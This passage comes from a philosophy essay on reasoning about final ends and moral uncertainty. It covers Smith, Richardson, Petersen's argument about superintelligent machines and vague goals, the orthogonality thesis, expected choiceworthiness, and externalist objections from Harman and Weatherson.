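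His replacement argument starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing come with their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, is one that gets its nourishment efficiently from a host. Smith thinks an ideal agent *robustly* does what it has most reason to do, meaning that it would still do so if circumstances were somewhat different. Its future self could threaten this by wanting something else, and other agents could threaten it by getting in the way. Both threats shrink if every ideal agent wants everyone to be able to learn and to satisfy their desires, and wants not to interfere with anyone who is doing so. Smith therefore counts these two desires as part of being an ideal agent, and concludes that anyone who lacks them is open to criticism.

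This would give the rationalist an argument to offer the madman who wants a nuclear war, since a war would destroy almost everyone's ability to do anything. It would help Joan much less. Smith now thinks that, beyond the two shared desires, people may want whatever they happen to want, and he no longer requires them to agree.

Even the narrower conclusion is open to doubt. An agent might ask why it should care about being an excellent agent, since a tapeworm can be an excellent parasite without giving anybody a reason to admire it. A powerful tyrant may also be secure without wanting to leave other people alone. Smith would reply that the tyrant's success is fragile because he might have been weaker. That is true, but it isn't obvious why it gives a tyrant who is in fact strong a reason to want to leave others alone. Smith defers the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best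 one.

### Making a vague goal definite

Reasoning about goals can be useful even if rational agents would never converge on the same ones. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to Kolnai the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Richardson (1994) describes one way to reason about ends in *Specifying ends*, a chapter of *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*. To *specify* an end is to replace it with a more definite version. This differs from finding a means to the end and from deducing what to do from a strict rule. A person's initial end need not cover every possible act, so she can add qualifications as she learns more.

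Garver's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book of the same title, sets out three objections and Richardson's replies. The first is that deliberation starts from ends and so cannot be about them. But someone who sets out to be a doctor may find that the more she learns about medicine, the better law school looks. The second is that goals with no common measure cannot be compared rationally. Richardson replies that some of our firmest judgements are about particular cases, and we can use those to correct the general principles that seemed to rank above them. The third is that an ultimate end has nothing above it to justify it. Garver compares Richardson's answer with Charles Taylor's view that a good life is good partly because of what it includes, and does not give those things their value.

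To keep the choice of version from being arbitrary, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* proposes that a person should take the one that best fits all her other ends, some of which she may notice only when a situation brings them to her attention. Joan's choice shows how far this standard can take her. As before, the bank job scores 90 for wealth and 30 for family time, and the job near home scores 50 and 80. She wants "a good life", and suppose she is also sure of the following:

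- She never wants to worry about rent again.
- She wants to do well by her children.
- She was right to spend a month nursing her father, although it cost her a bonus.

She then tries three versions of her goal:

| "A good life" means | Fits what she is sure of? | Minimum wealth | Minimum family time | Job that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much money as possible | No, because of her father | None | None | Both, but the bank pays more |
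| Freedom from money worries, and sharing her children's ordinary days | Yes | 45 | 60 | Near home |
| Giving her children the chances she never had, and being there in a crisis | Yes | 80 | 25 | Bank |

Joan has found a reason to reject the goal she was pursuing, and each remaining version is definite enough for her to reason about means. But two versions fit equally well and would lead her to opposite jobs. If she thinks harder about her children, she may discover a reason to prefer one of them. If she finds no such reason, then on Richardson's account she must decide for herself when to stop deliberating, because no ultimate principle settles that for her.

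A Humean can accept nearly all of this. Bernard Williams, whose account of reasons is broadly Humean, counted working out what would make an evening entertaining as ordinary deliberation for someone who wants entertainment. On that view, Joan is only discovering what would satisfy a desire she already has. Rationalists answer that a desire for "a good life" is too empty to guide her deliberation. Aristotle remarked that calling happiness the chief good seems a platitude. The rationalist answer is persuasive where Joan's goal really is indeterminate, since her existing desires then don't settle what a good life would be for her. But for the same reason, she cannot be finding *the* right goal, only adopting one of several acceptable ones. Checking that a goal fits a person's other ends also gives no protection to someone whose ends are all bad in the same way, like a madman whose every other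 wish depends on the war.

People can also rationally pursue some goals without defining them exactly. Sergio Tenenbaum, who bases instrumental rationality on what people are doing rather than on what they intend, argues that many of our ends are indeterminate and that we pursue them over long periods. Suppose Joan wants to share her children's ordinary days. A year of late meetings would defeat that end even though no single meeting would, so she could fail without making any choice that was wrong on its own. She needs a suitable pattern of action over the year, and setting a precise quota of dinners is only one way to get it.

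### Petersen's argument from vague goals to ethics

Petersen argues that vague goals would force a very intelligent machine to reason about its ends in a similar way. A machine told to maximise paperclips must decide whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a clip counts if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. Its programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is.

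Learning a new final goal looks impossible for a machine because of what Petersen calls *Hume's dilemma*. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, the reason must come from some deeper standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen's answer is coherence, which he thinks has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. People seem to do something like this. When Scrooge comes to value warmth over money, we think that his values have changed and that he is better for it. Even so, *Machines learning values* (2020) still lists learning final values among the philosophical problems facing AI safety.

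His route from coherence to ethics has four steps:

1. A coherent agent makes plans that its future self will not try to defeat.
2. Software can copy and divide itself, so a machine has no sharp boundary between its future selves and its descendants. What connects them is a shared goal.
3. The connection also runs backwards. The machine descends from its designers, so it learns its own goal partly by learning theirs, and they presumably wanted paperclips that people could use.
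4. There is no sharp boundary between the designers' goals and everyone else's. The machine therefore looks for coherence among all creatures' goals, which Petersen thinks plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

Sharon Street's character Hortense illustrates the first step. Like Parfit's man, she does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, knowing that she will try to cancel when the day comes. She might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks she is more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. That may be right about Hortense, but a machine that scores each day's output by that day's goal has no such conflict, so not every agent needs goals that stay consistent over time.

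The later steps are weaker. An agent can know exactly what shaped it without adopting that purpose as its own. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, yet people who understand this still use contraception. Blurred boundaries don't imply equal concern either. A hill is higher than the valley below it, even though no sharp line separates them. A machine could give its own goal great weight and other people's almost none, and still be coherent.

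Petersen allows that programmers might describe a simple goal exactly, down to a paperclip's alloy and dimensions, and that his argument would then give no protection. The argument also relies on several plausible claims all being true, so he puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at only about 30%.

### Whether knowing the right goal would change the agent

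Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants. This view counts against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis only if a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the moral facts and knowing them would change its goals.

The forum post *The Superwisdom Thesis* includes the ability to tell the valuable from the worthless in its definition of intelligence. A commenter replied that a superintelligence would recognise elegance, but that elegance does not in itself make anything valuable. Bostrom's thesis is about skill at prediction and planning, and redefining intelligence doesn't settle whether that skill brings good goals with it. *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis* argues that intelligence and goals are linked in complexity, because an agent with a richer picture of the world represents even a piece of cheese in a richer way. This supports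 Petersen's suspicion that an intelligent machine could not have a very simple goal, but a complicated goal can be just as bad as a simple one.

The claim about motivation is harder to establish. Smith holds that someone who judges an act right but feels no inclination to do it is irrational, because her desires do not cohere with her beliefs. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, argues that Smith's defence of this claim fails. Kant was troubled by the same problem and wrote that it is impossible to see how "a mere thought" could produce a feeling of pleasure or displeasure.

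Korsgaard replies that morality has no special difficulty here. A desire for an end may cause a desire for the means, but that does not explain how the end gives anyone a *reason* to take them. The man on the windowsill wanted to live and knew how to, and he still did not move. So even means-end rationality involves a capacity to act because one sees that one's situation requires it. A rationalist can say that if people have this capacity, it is no mystery that they can use it when they see that a goal is wrong.

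This is a good answer to anyone who finds moral motivation uniquely puzzling, but it does not show that the capacity must extend from means to ends. To refute the orthogonality thesis, rationalists would have to show that Bostrom's superb planner with no grasp of moral facts could not exist, and neither the argument from coherence nor the argument from convergence shows that. Bostrom's side has not proved that such a planner is possible either, since describing one without contradiction is only some evidence that it is.

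An agent that already wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, largely avoids the problem of motivation. A new belief about what is right will change its plans just as a new belief about penicillin would, and both Humeans and rationalists can explain why. But such an agent often has to act before it has found out what is right.

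## The view that an agent should hedge across the goals it might have

Some philosophers think that an agent unsure which goal is right should *hedge* by choosing an act that does tolerably well on several possible goals instead of best on one. In their view, this uncertainty calls for the same caution people take against unlikely dangers. A driver who expects to arrive safely still wears a seat belt, because wearing it takes almost no effort and could save her life in a crash.

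Most people have grounds for this kind of doubt. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, points out that thoughtful people still disagree about the basic principles of ethics after centuries of debate, and that practices many societies once accepted, such as slavery, now seem repugnant. People also tend to be overconfident. When researchers ask people for a range they are 90% sure contains some date or quantity, the true answer falls outside it much more than 10% of the time. Nobody can check moral answers this way, but there is little reason to expect people to be better calibrated about them.

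### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The best-known way to hedge treats doubt about what matters like doubt about facts. An act's *choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral or evaluative theory. A person's *credence* in a theory is her degree of belief in it, between 0 and 1. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, she multiplies each theory's verdict on an act by her credence in the theory, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total:

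EC(act) = sum over theories of [credence in theory × choiceworthiness of act on that theory]

*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends this rule with the case of Susan, a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would save Anne but leave her disabled, or cure Charlotte completely. Giving each of them half would save both, but leave each with slightly less than half the welfare of a healthy life. Susan is sure that the patients' welfare should simply be added together, but she thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or as much as a human's.

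| Option | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Score if only Anne counts | Score if both count | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug wins easily, although Susan is certain that it is not the best option. It is a close second on both views, while each of the other options is a disaster on one of them. Splitting would win even without even odds, as long as her credence that Charlotte counts is between about 2% and 96%.

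The same calculation applies to a person's own good. Suppose Joan thinks wealth is equally likely to deserve a weight of 0.4 or 0.7 in her life. Her two offers then have almost equal expected scores, 63.5 for the job near home and 63 for the job at the bank. Now the bank offers her a post at a local branch, which scores 72 for wealth and 62 for family time. Its overall score is 66 at the lower weight and 69 at the higher. It is not the best job at either weight, but its expected score of 67.5 is the highest of the three.

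Joan can reason like this only if her goal is uncertain. If it is indeterminate, there is no fact about whether the weight is 0.4, so a 50% credence that it is can't be right or wrong.

### Why doubt about goals should count at all

One argument for hedging appeals to *dominance*. Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. She is fairly sure that animal welfare doesn't matter morally, but finds the opposite view plausible. The risotto is better on one view she takes seriously and worse on none, so ordering the foie gras seems a mistake even if animal welfare doesn't matter. If it is, what Jane ought to do depends partly on her moral doubts.

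This argument can be taken too far, because true dominance is rare and most practical conclusions depend on how likely each theory is and how much is at stake on it. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, argues that people in rich countries must give away a large part of their income. Everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, but MacAskill and Ord argue that this doesn't mean anyone with the slightest credence in Singer's view ought to give. Someone who rejects his argument probably thinks she has some reason to spend the money on herself or her family. They estimate that donating $3,400 does as much good as saving a child's life. On their rough reckoning, a 10% credence in Singer's view is enough to make giving the right choice, while a credence below 1% may not be.

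The second argument is that people need guidance they can use. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions, and the doctor cannot find out which. Each condition has a drug that cures it completely but kills anyone with the other condition. A third drug almost cures either one. "Give the drug that will work best" is useless advice to this doctor, and gambling on a complete cure would be reckless. "Do what the true moral theory requires" is useless to Susan for the same reason.

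These arguments support letting doubt about goals count somehow, but they don't show that it should count in exactly the way the formula requires. For that, MacAskill and Ord rely on the claim that doubt about facts and doubt about morality don differ in no relevant way. Someone might be sure that it is wrong to eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons, without knowing whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. If different rules applied to the two kinds of doubt, she might have to work out which kind she had before ordering dinner, which seems absurd.

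The case for hedging still applies even though moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been different. The thousandth digit of pi could not have been different either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is a 7.

This is a good argument, but its conclusion is conditional. MacAskill and Ord accept that some rule other than maximising expected utility might be right for doubt about facts, perhaps one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. They claim only that the same rule should apply to doubt about morality. Someone who agrees with Thoma that rational people need not maximise expected utility can still hedge, but has no reason to use this formula.

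### Comparing stakes across theories

The drug case is unusually easy because both views measure welfare and disagree only about whose welfare counts. Other cases are much harder. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes a lottery winner who wants to give the money to whoever has the best moral claim to it. She has a 40% credence in an impartial theory that values giving it to a malaria charity at 1,000 and giving it to her family at 10. She has a 60% credence in a theory of special obligations that values these options at 40 and 60. Giving to the charity therefore has an expected value of 424, compared with 40 for giving to her family.

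But this result depends on how the two theories' scores are scaled. If she multiplies both scores on the family-centred theory by 100, that theory's ranking of the options and the ratios between its differences stay the same, yet her family now comes out ahead, by 3,604 to 2,800. Unless something fixes the exchange rate between the two theories, she can't use the formula to decide.

One proposal for comparing moral theories is to look for common ground between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does. She can treat a unit of welfare as worth the same on both views and measure everything else against it. MacAskill and Ord add an extreme case in which one theory counts everybody's wellbeing and the other counts everybody's except Richard Nixon's. It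 would be strange to say that these two theories cannot be compared. So some comparisons make sense, and anyone who denies this has to explain such cases away.

However, even theories that look similar can agree on some comparisons without fixing a single exchange rate between their units of value. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares utilitarianism, which adds up wellbeing, with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but equating the value of saving one person on each theory gives a rate that depends on who is saved. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years, and prioritarians value a life at the square root of its length. If the patient is 16, the drug is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism. If the patient is 64, it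 is worth 9 and √73 − √64, or about 0.54. One prioritarian unit would therefore equal nine utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

Tarsney suggests looking beyond the theories' verdicts to the claims about the nature of value that explain them. This could extend the common ground, but theories that disagree about why anything matters may share as little in those claims as in their verdicts.

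MacAskill and colleagues prefer a *universal scale* of choiceworthiness, which is independent of any theory and on which each theory places acts. The lottery winner's question about exchange rates would then have an answer. But the numbers may be just a convenient way to represent how a theory ranks acts and gambles, in which case the scale has nothing to measure. The scale also allows two theories to agree about every choice while one makes everything a thousand times more important. It is hard to see what evidence could favour either theory, yet the lottery winner's decision might depend on the choice between them.

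### Giving every theory an equal say

Even if there is no true exchange rate between two theories, an agent may want to avoid favouring one by accident. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the risk with total utilitarianism, which values the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which values the mean. If an agent treats the two theories' stakes as equal in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will determine almost every real choice about population, because its stakes grow with the number of people. If the agent treats them as equal in a world with 10^100 inhabitants, average utilitarianism will determine almost every choice instead.

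The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the *range* of each theory, the gap in value between its best and worst options. If an agent does this separately for each decision, the exchange rate between theories changes from one decision to the next, and she can end up with a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative on every theory she takes seriously. If she does it once for all possible options, she cannot include theories on which value has no upper limit.

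Equalising the range also gives too much influence to theories that sort acts into two extreme groups. Suppose someone has a 1% credence in a theory that classes acts only as permitted or forbidden, and forbids all lies. Her other 99% is in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing ten billion people to live in agony up to saving ten billion lives. With equal ranges, one lie is as bad on the first theory as the agony of ten billion people is on the second. She would have to tell the truth to a murderer looking for her family, even if her credence in the first theory were 0.000001%.

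MacAskill and colleagues therefore equalise the *variance* across theories, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. To do this, the agent subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A theory that puts most of its options at the two extremes has a large variance for its range, so its scores shrink more than those of a theory with the same range but a smaller variance.

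A geometrical argument also supports using the variance. With two options, each theory is a point on a graph whose coordinates are its scores for the two options. Theories indifferent between the options lie on the diagonal and have no influence on the decision. A natural measure of a theory's influence is its distance from that line, which is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. The same holds for any finite number of options. Theories with the same variance therefore have the same influence, at least on this measure.

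The argument leaves open which options to include. An agent who equalises variance across all possible options must decide how much each of infinitely many options counts, and every obvious way of doing so is partly arbitrary. If she includes only the options in front of her, hedging loses most of its appeal. With two options, every theory that prefers one of them ends up with scores of +1 and −1. The lottery winner, who has a 60% credence in the theory that favours her family, would then give them the money however much is at stake on the other theory, just as she would if she followed her most probable theory.

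Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects to giving theories equal influence. Suppose someone is split evenly between Singer's demanding view and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. She should surely spend far more of her time and money on helping others than on bowling, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. Giving the two views equal influence removes this difference in stakes. MacAskill and colleagues can answer that they equalise influence only between incomparable theories, and that Singer's view can be compared with a relaxed one. But this reply makes it more urgent to say which theories are comparable, and in many important cases there is no accepted answer.

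### Theories that only rank options

Some theories only rank actions, so they have no scores to equalise. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it seems meaningless to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating such theories like voters, with each theory's vote weighted by the agent's credence in it.

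In their example, Julia is a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent, but she knows that acquitting him will start a deadly riot. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him, and she is divided between three theories:

| Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

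Convicting is most likely to be the best option, but it has a 65% chance of being the worst. A retrial is certain to be at least second best. The *Borda rule* gives an option one point for every option it beats on a theory, multiplies those points by the percentage credence in that theory, and adds up the results across theories. Retrial scores 134, acquittal 96 and conviction 70, so Julia should order a retrial.

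Many voting theorists would instead compare options in pairs and choose any option that beats each of the others. This gives the same answer for Julia, but in other cases the pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. MacAskill and Ord describe Ursula, who divides her credence almost equally between three theories. She starts with A and swaps whenever the new option is probably better than the one she has. She swaps A for B, B for C, and then C for a slightly worse version of A. Each swap was probably an improvement, but according to all three theories she ends up worse off than when she started.

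Methods that compare options in pairs have another defect. When an agent becomes more confident in a theory, these methods can lead her to switch to an option that the theory ranks below her previous one. The Borda rule avoids this.

Under the Borda rule, the result depends on how finely the agent divides her options. The rule gives an option one point for each option below it in a ranking, multiplied by her percentage credence in that ranking. Suppose Joan has a 60% credence in a ranking that puts the bank first and 40% in one that puts the job near home first. The bank wins by 60 to 40. Then the employer near home lets her choose between starting on Monday and on Tuesday, and both rankings slightly favour Monday. The bank now scores 120, the Monday start 140 and the Tuesday start 40. Under the rule, Joan should now take the job near home, only because she was offered a start date she would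 never choose. Counting near-duplicates as a single option would solve this, but she would then need a rule for identifying them.

### Parliaments and bargains

Voting on one decision at a time ignores the possibility of compromise. In 2021, Toby Newberry and Toby Ord explored the idea of an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. As Baker summarises the view, the delegates debate and bargain before they decide. Delegates for a theory on which one issue matters enormously could give way on other issues in return for getting their way on that one. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2023) approach moral uncertainty through bargaining theory, which economists use to study how people with conflicting aims reach agreements.

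John Nash's standard model of bargaining offers one way to make the idea exact. For each option, the agent works out the gain on each theory compared with what would happen if the talks failed. If her credences are equal, she chooses the option with the highest product of gains among those that are not a loss on either theory. If they are unequal, she first raises each gain to the power of her credence in that theory.

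In the drug case, suppose that if the talks fail, Susan tosses a coin between giving everything to Anne and giving everything to Charlotte. If only Anne counts, the toss is worth 25, and splitting the drug gains 24 over that. If both patients count, the toss is worth 75, and splitting gains 23. The product of the two gains is 552. Giving either patient the whole vial is a loss on one of the theories, so splitting is again the best option. If Susan multiplied all the scores on one theory by a million, every product would grow by the same factor and the result would not change, so she needs no exchange rate between the theories.

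The model needs a fallback for when the delegates fail to agree, and the choice of fallback can determine the outcome. Suppose Susan will give Anne the whole vial unless the delegates agree on something else. Splitting the drug gains 48 points on the theory that both patients count, but it is blocked because it loses one point on the theory that only Anne counts. Real negotiators have a fallback because they can walk away, but nothing similar determines what happens when imaginary delegates fail to agree. And because scaling up a theory's scores doesn't change the result, bargaining, like equal variance, cannot account for the possibility that one theory really does have more at stake.

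### When a tiny credence takes over

A method that is sensitive to stakes runs into the opposite problem, *fanaticism*, in which a theory that the agent thinks almost certainly false controls her decisions because its stakes are so high. Baker gives this example:

| Act | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | High-stakes theory (credence 0.00001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
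| Y | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |

The agent must do Y, even though she is 99.999% sure that X is better. Infinite stakes create a worse problem. If she has any credence in a theory on which an act is infinitely good and any in one on which it is infinitely bad, the act's expected choiceworthiness is undefined. An open-minded person probably has both credences about every act, so the formula can't rank any of her options.

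MacAskill and Ord's main reply is that doubt about facts raises the same problem. Someone who thinks there is any chance of an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers can enter faces it whatever her moral views. They conclude that whatever solves the problem for facts should also solve it for morality. Baker doubts this because the usual solutions work less well when the doubt is about morality.

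One proposal is to limit how good or bad anything can be. But some serious moral theories have no such limit. For example, if each extra happy life makes the world better by the same amount, adding lives can improve the world without limit. Someone unsure about morality cannot simply assume that all such theories are false.

She could instead cap the effect of choiceworthiness on her decisions, with a curve that is nearly straight for small values and never rises above 100. With the curve Baker uses, X in the example is worth 9.97 and Y about 5, so she does X. The cap causes a problem when both theories involve high stakes. Suppose she can either gain 100,000 on a theory with a credence of 49%, or gain 10,000 on a theory with a credence of 51%. Both gains are now worth almost exactly 100, so she chooses the smaller one because its theory is slightly more likely. Without the cap, the expected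 values would have been 49,000 and 5,100, and she would have chosen the larger gain.

Another solution is to ignore very small probabilities. Any cut-off seems arbitrary, and an agent can move a theory below it by splitting the theory into several versions. Small risks also add up over a lifetime, so ignoring each one can lead to near-certain disaster.

It may seem more reasonable to leave out only possibilities that one *knows* to be false. Most of us know that a mugger who promises us a vast fortune in return for our wallet is lying. Baker replies that nobody similarly knows that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Multiplying the stakes of any plausible theory by a billion produces a second theory that gives the same verdicts for the same reasons, so no ordinary argument can show that the second theory is false. This reply relies on the universal scale, since without one it makes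 no sense to say that the second theory has higher stakes. A defender of hedging could therefore avoid the reply by giving up the scale, but would lose many of the comparisons that made hedging possible.

MacAskill and Ord also make a more specific proposal for theories with absolute prohibitions. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which lying is clearly right here, and has a 1% credence in a view on which lying is infinitely worse than letting people die. If a life has the same value on both theories, the lie is infinitely bad and he must not tell it. But perhaps lying is equally bad on both theories instead. Under utilitarianism, the net benefit of saving the ten people is 99 times the harm of the lie, so Doug should lie as long as his credence in this second way of comparing the theories is more than 1/99 of his credence in the absolute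 prohibition.

This gives the intuitive answer, but it doesn't remove the fanaticism. Doug's decision still depends entirely on comparing two possibilities that may both be very unlikely, and everything else he believes about ethics can only break a tie.

Some philosophers accept fanaticism, and there is a surprisingly good argument for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between two options that affects, say, a million people. The first is certain to benefit one of them, chosen by lottery. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of giving everyone a slightly larger benefit. Each person is equally likely to benefit either way but would gain more from the second option, so it is better for everyone. Yet choosing it means giving up a certain good for a minute chance of an enormous one.

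On the other hand, an agent who always lets sufficiently high stakes outweigh low probabilities must value some gambles more than any of their possible outcomes. Such an agent will sometimes accept a loss to avoid learning the truth. That is hard to accept for anyone who hedges in order to act well while unsure what is right.

Makins thinks the trouble begins with taking numbers from theories. He would have the agent ask how much she would want to do an act, supposing the theory were true, rather than how much value the act has according to the theory. She multiplies the strength of each such desire by her credence in the theory and adds up the results as before. Because the desires all belong to one mind, she can compare them without converting one theory's values into another's. She can also use the method with the Ten Commandments, which contain no numerical values. And a theory with astronomical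 stakes need not dominate her decision, because instrumental rationality doesn't require her to care about it in proportion to those stakes.

This version of hedging probably fits best with Hume's view of reason, and it handles the technical problems well. But it weakens the protection that made hedging attractive, because an agent whose desires are badly wrong may have equally bad desires about what to do if they are wrong. The madman who wants a nuclear war might have no desire to avoid one even on the supposition that killing millions of people is monstrous, in which case his hedging would not save anybody. Makins would let us criticise the man's desires, but not his means-end reasoning.

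### Goals the agent has not thought of

All these methods start from a list of theories and the agent's credence in each. A theory that is not on the list gets no weight, so hedging can protect only the goals that the agent has thought of. Suppose it has never occurred to Susan that a chimpanzee's welfare might matter. Her table has one column of scores, in which giving Anne the whole vial scores 50 and splitting it scores 49. She follows the rule and lets Charlotte die. If Charlotte's welfare does count, Susan has chosen an outcome worth 50 over one worth 98, and her calculation could not have revealed the mistake.

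Susan might try to allow for this by reserving 10% of her credence for "some theory I have not thought of". That would be honest, but it would not help her choose, because she cannot score her options under a theory she does not know.

Hedging therefore helps most when a goal is uncertain and the agent knows the main candidates. It helps much less when the goal is mis-specified and the agent doesn't suspect it, because an agent has to doubt its goal before it can hedge against being wrong about it. If Joan has come to treat her salary as the whole of a good life, she gives family time zero weight, and the bank job looks to her like both the safe choice and the best one.

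The history of ethics suggests that such gaps are common. Tarsney expects our descendants to find many of our moral beliefs absurd, some in ways that even the most thoughtful people today could not guess. Someone raised among people who all accepted slavery might have hedged conscientiously across every moral view she had met without ever finding a reason to object to it.

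## The view that doubt about goals should not be hedged

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, imagines a slaveholder in the early 1800s who beats the people he has enslaved when he thinks they have worked badly. He is 90% sure that morality requires the beatings, though he thinks stopping would be only a minor wrong. Some abolitionist speeches have left him with a 10% credence that the beatings are deeply wrong. If he hedged, he would stop, because continuing might be a much worse wrong than stopping. Harman agrees that the slaveholder should stop but argues that his doubts are irrelevant, because knowing that he is beating captives who work without pay gives him sufficient reason.

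Harman's position is a form of *normative externalism*, the view that what a person ought to do depends on what really matters and on her beliefs about the facts, but not on her beliefs about what matters. Weatherson (2014) also defends this view in *Running Risks Morally*. Brian Hedden reaches a similar conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he does so because he thinks hedging requires comparisons between theories that nobody can make.

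In another of Harman's cases, a father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he ought to keep his promise, but a conservative speaker has left him with a 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, maximising expected choiceworthiness requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks that he should teach her, and that she could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew he was only being careful. Hedging harms the daughter, although it helps the slaveholder, because the view her father favours is true and the slaveholder's is false.

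Externalists still recommend caution about facts. Weatherson describes Carla, who is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains syrup and not arsenic, but who must not use it. Martha, who has studied the ethics of eating meat and is almost sure, correctly in this example, that it is permissible, may order the steak despite her remaining doubt.

Some caution that seems moral is really caution about facts. The philosopher Dan Moller imagines a medical school dean whose ethics committee has ten members. Four of them consider one research plan a moral catastrophe, and avoiding it would take only a little extra paperwork. Weatherson replies that the dean should listen if the four know something about the plan's effects, because the plan might hurt someone, but that he doesn't have to if everyone agrees about the effects and the four only hold a different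 philosophical theory.

### Sincere mistakes and blame

Harman's main argument concerns people who are certain of a terrible moral view. Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its money. In outline, the argument is:

1. If what people ought to do depends on their moral beliefs, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to act on it.
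2. People are to blame for an act only if, given their beliefs, they ought not to have done it.
3. So if what people ought to do depends on their moral beliefs, Max is not to blame for the killings.
4. But Max is to blame, so what people ought to do does not depend on their moral beliefs.

A woman who gives her dying husband poison, with every reason to think it will cure him, is not to blame. Harman says this is because she doesn't know she is poisoning him, whereas Max knows he is killing innocent people. Weatherson similarly argues that a woman whose spouse falls ill after dinner at a good restaurant has nothing to be ashamed of, but that a 1950s father who saved for his son's college education and not his daughter's should feel ashamed when he sees his mistake, however common his attitudes were.

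Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, agrees that it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi because he was very confident, but replies that blame depends on how reasonable a person's confidence is, not how strong it is. His reply to Harman, *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, also takes this approach. But Harman argues that Max may have thought about morality as much as most people do, and that if people can justifiably learn moral views from others, his beliefs may even be justified. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* summarises a further objection from Weatherson. The standard is radically subjective if people should follow the principles they *think* their evidence supports, but external if they should follow the principles it really supports, because they can be wrong about what those are.

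A better reply is to reject step 2 for the kind of "ought" that hedgers have in mind. MacAskill and Ord point out that most hedgers defend hedging as a requirement of rationality, not of morality. Max might then act rationally given his beliefs and still be guilty of murder. Harman's argument shows that hedging can't make an act innocent, but people can hedge for reasons unrelated to blame.

### Caring about people or about being right

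Weatherson also objects to the motive behind hedging. Martha does not value a cow's interests above her dinner, and in the example she has no duty to. Her only reason to order tofu would be a desire to avoid doing wrong, whatever wrong turns out to be. Michael Smith called this kind of motivation a fetish. A good person who dives into a river to save a drowning child is moved by the child's danger, not by the thought that rescuing children is right.

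Weatherson thinks the same is true of a person's own good. Bob passes an art gallery on his way home. He knows the art is beautiful but won't move him. A colleague has argued that appreciating beauty is a large part of a good life, which Bob thinks is probably false. He would lose nothing by going in, yet Weatherson finds it perverse to go only because it *might* count as living well.

MacAskill and Ord doubt that Bob would give up nothing by making the visit, since he could do something he enjoys instead. They change the example so that he has two equally long routes home, one of which passes great architecture. It then seems sensible to take the route past the architecture. They also describe Rebecca, who is equally unsure whether a good life consists of pleasure or self-realisation. She can have a decadent life, a life of secluded study, or a life with almost as much pleasure as the first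 and almost as much self-realisation as the second. The third is clearly the sensible choice.

Rebecca can care about pleasure and self-realisation directly, so she need not have a fetish about living well. Likewise, Joan can hedge between wealth and family because she wants both. The objection is strongest against someone like Martha, who would be protecting something she doesn't care about at all. Even in cases like hers, Weatherson allows some exceptions, such as avoiding an act because it might be cowardly. He also admits that he has no satisfying account of people who make great sacrifices simply because they think it is right. A desire to do right may lead someone to discover that she has been ignoring a cow's suffering.

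### Doubt about how to handle doubt

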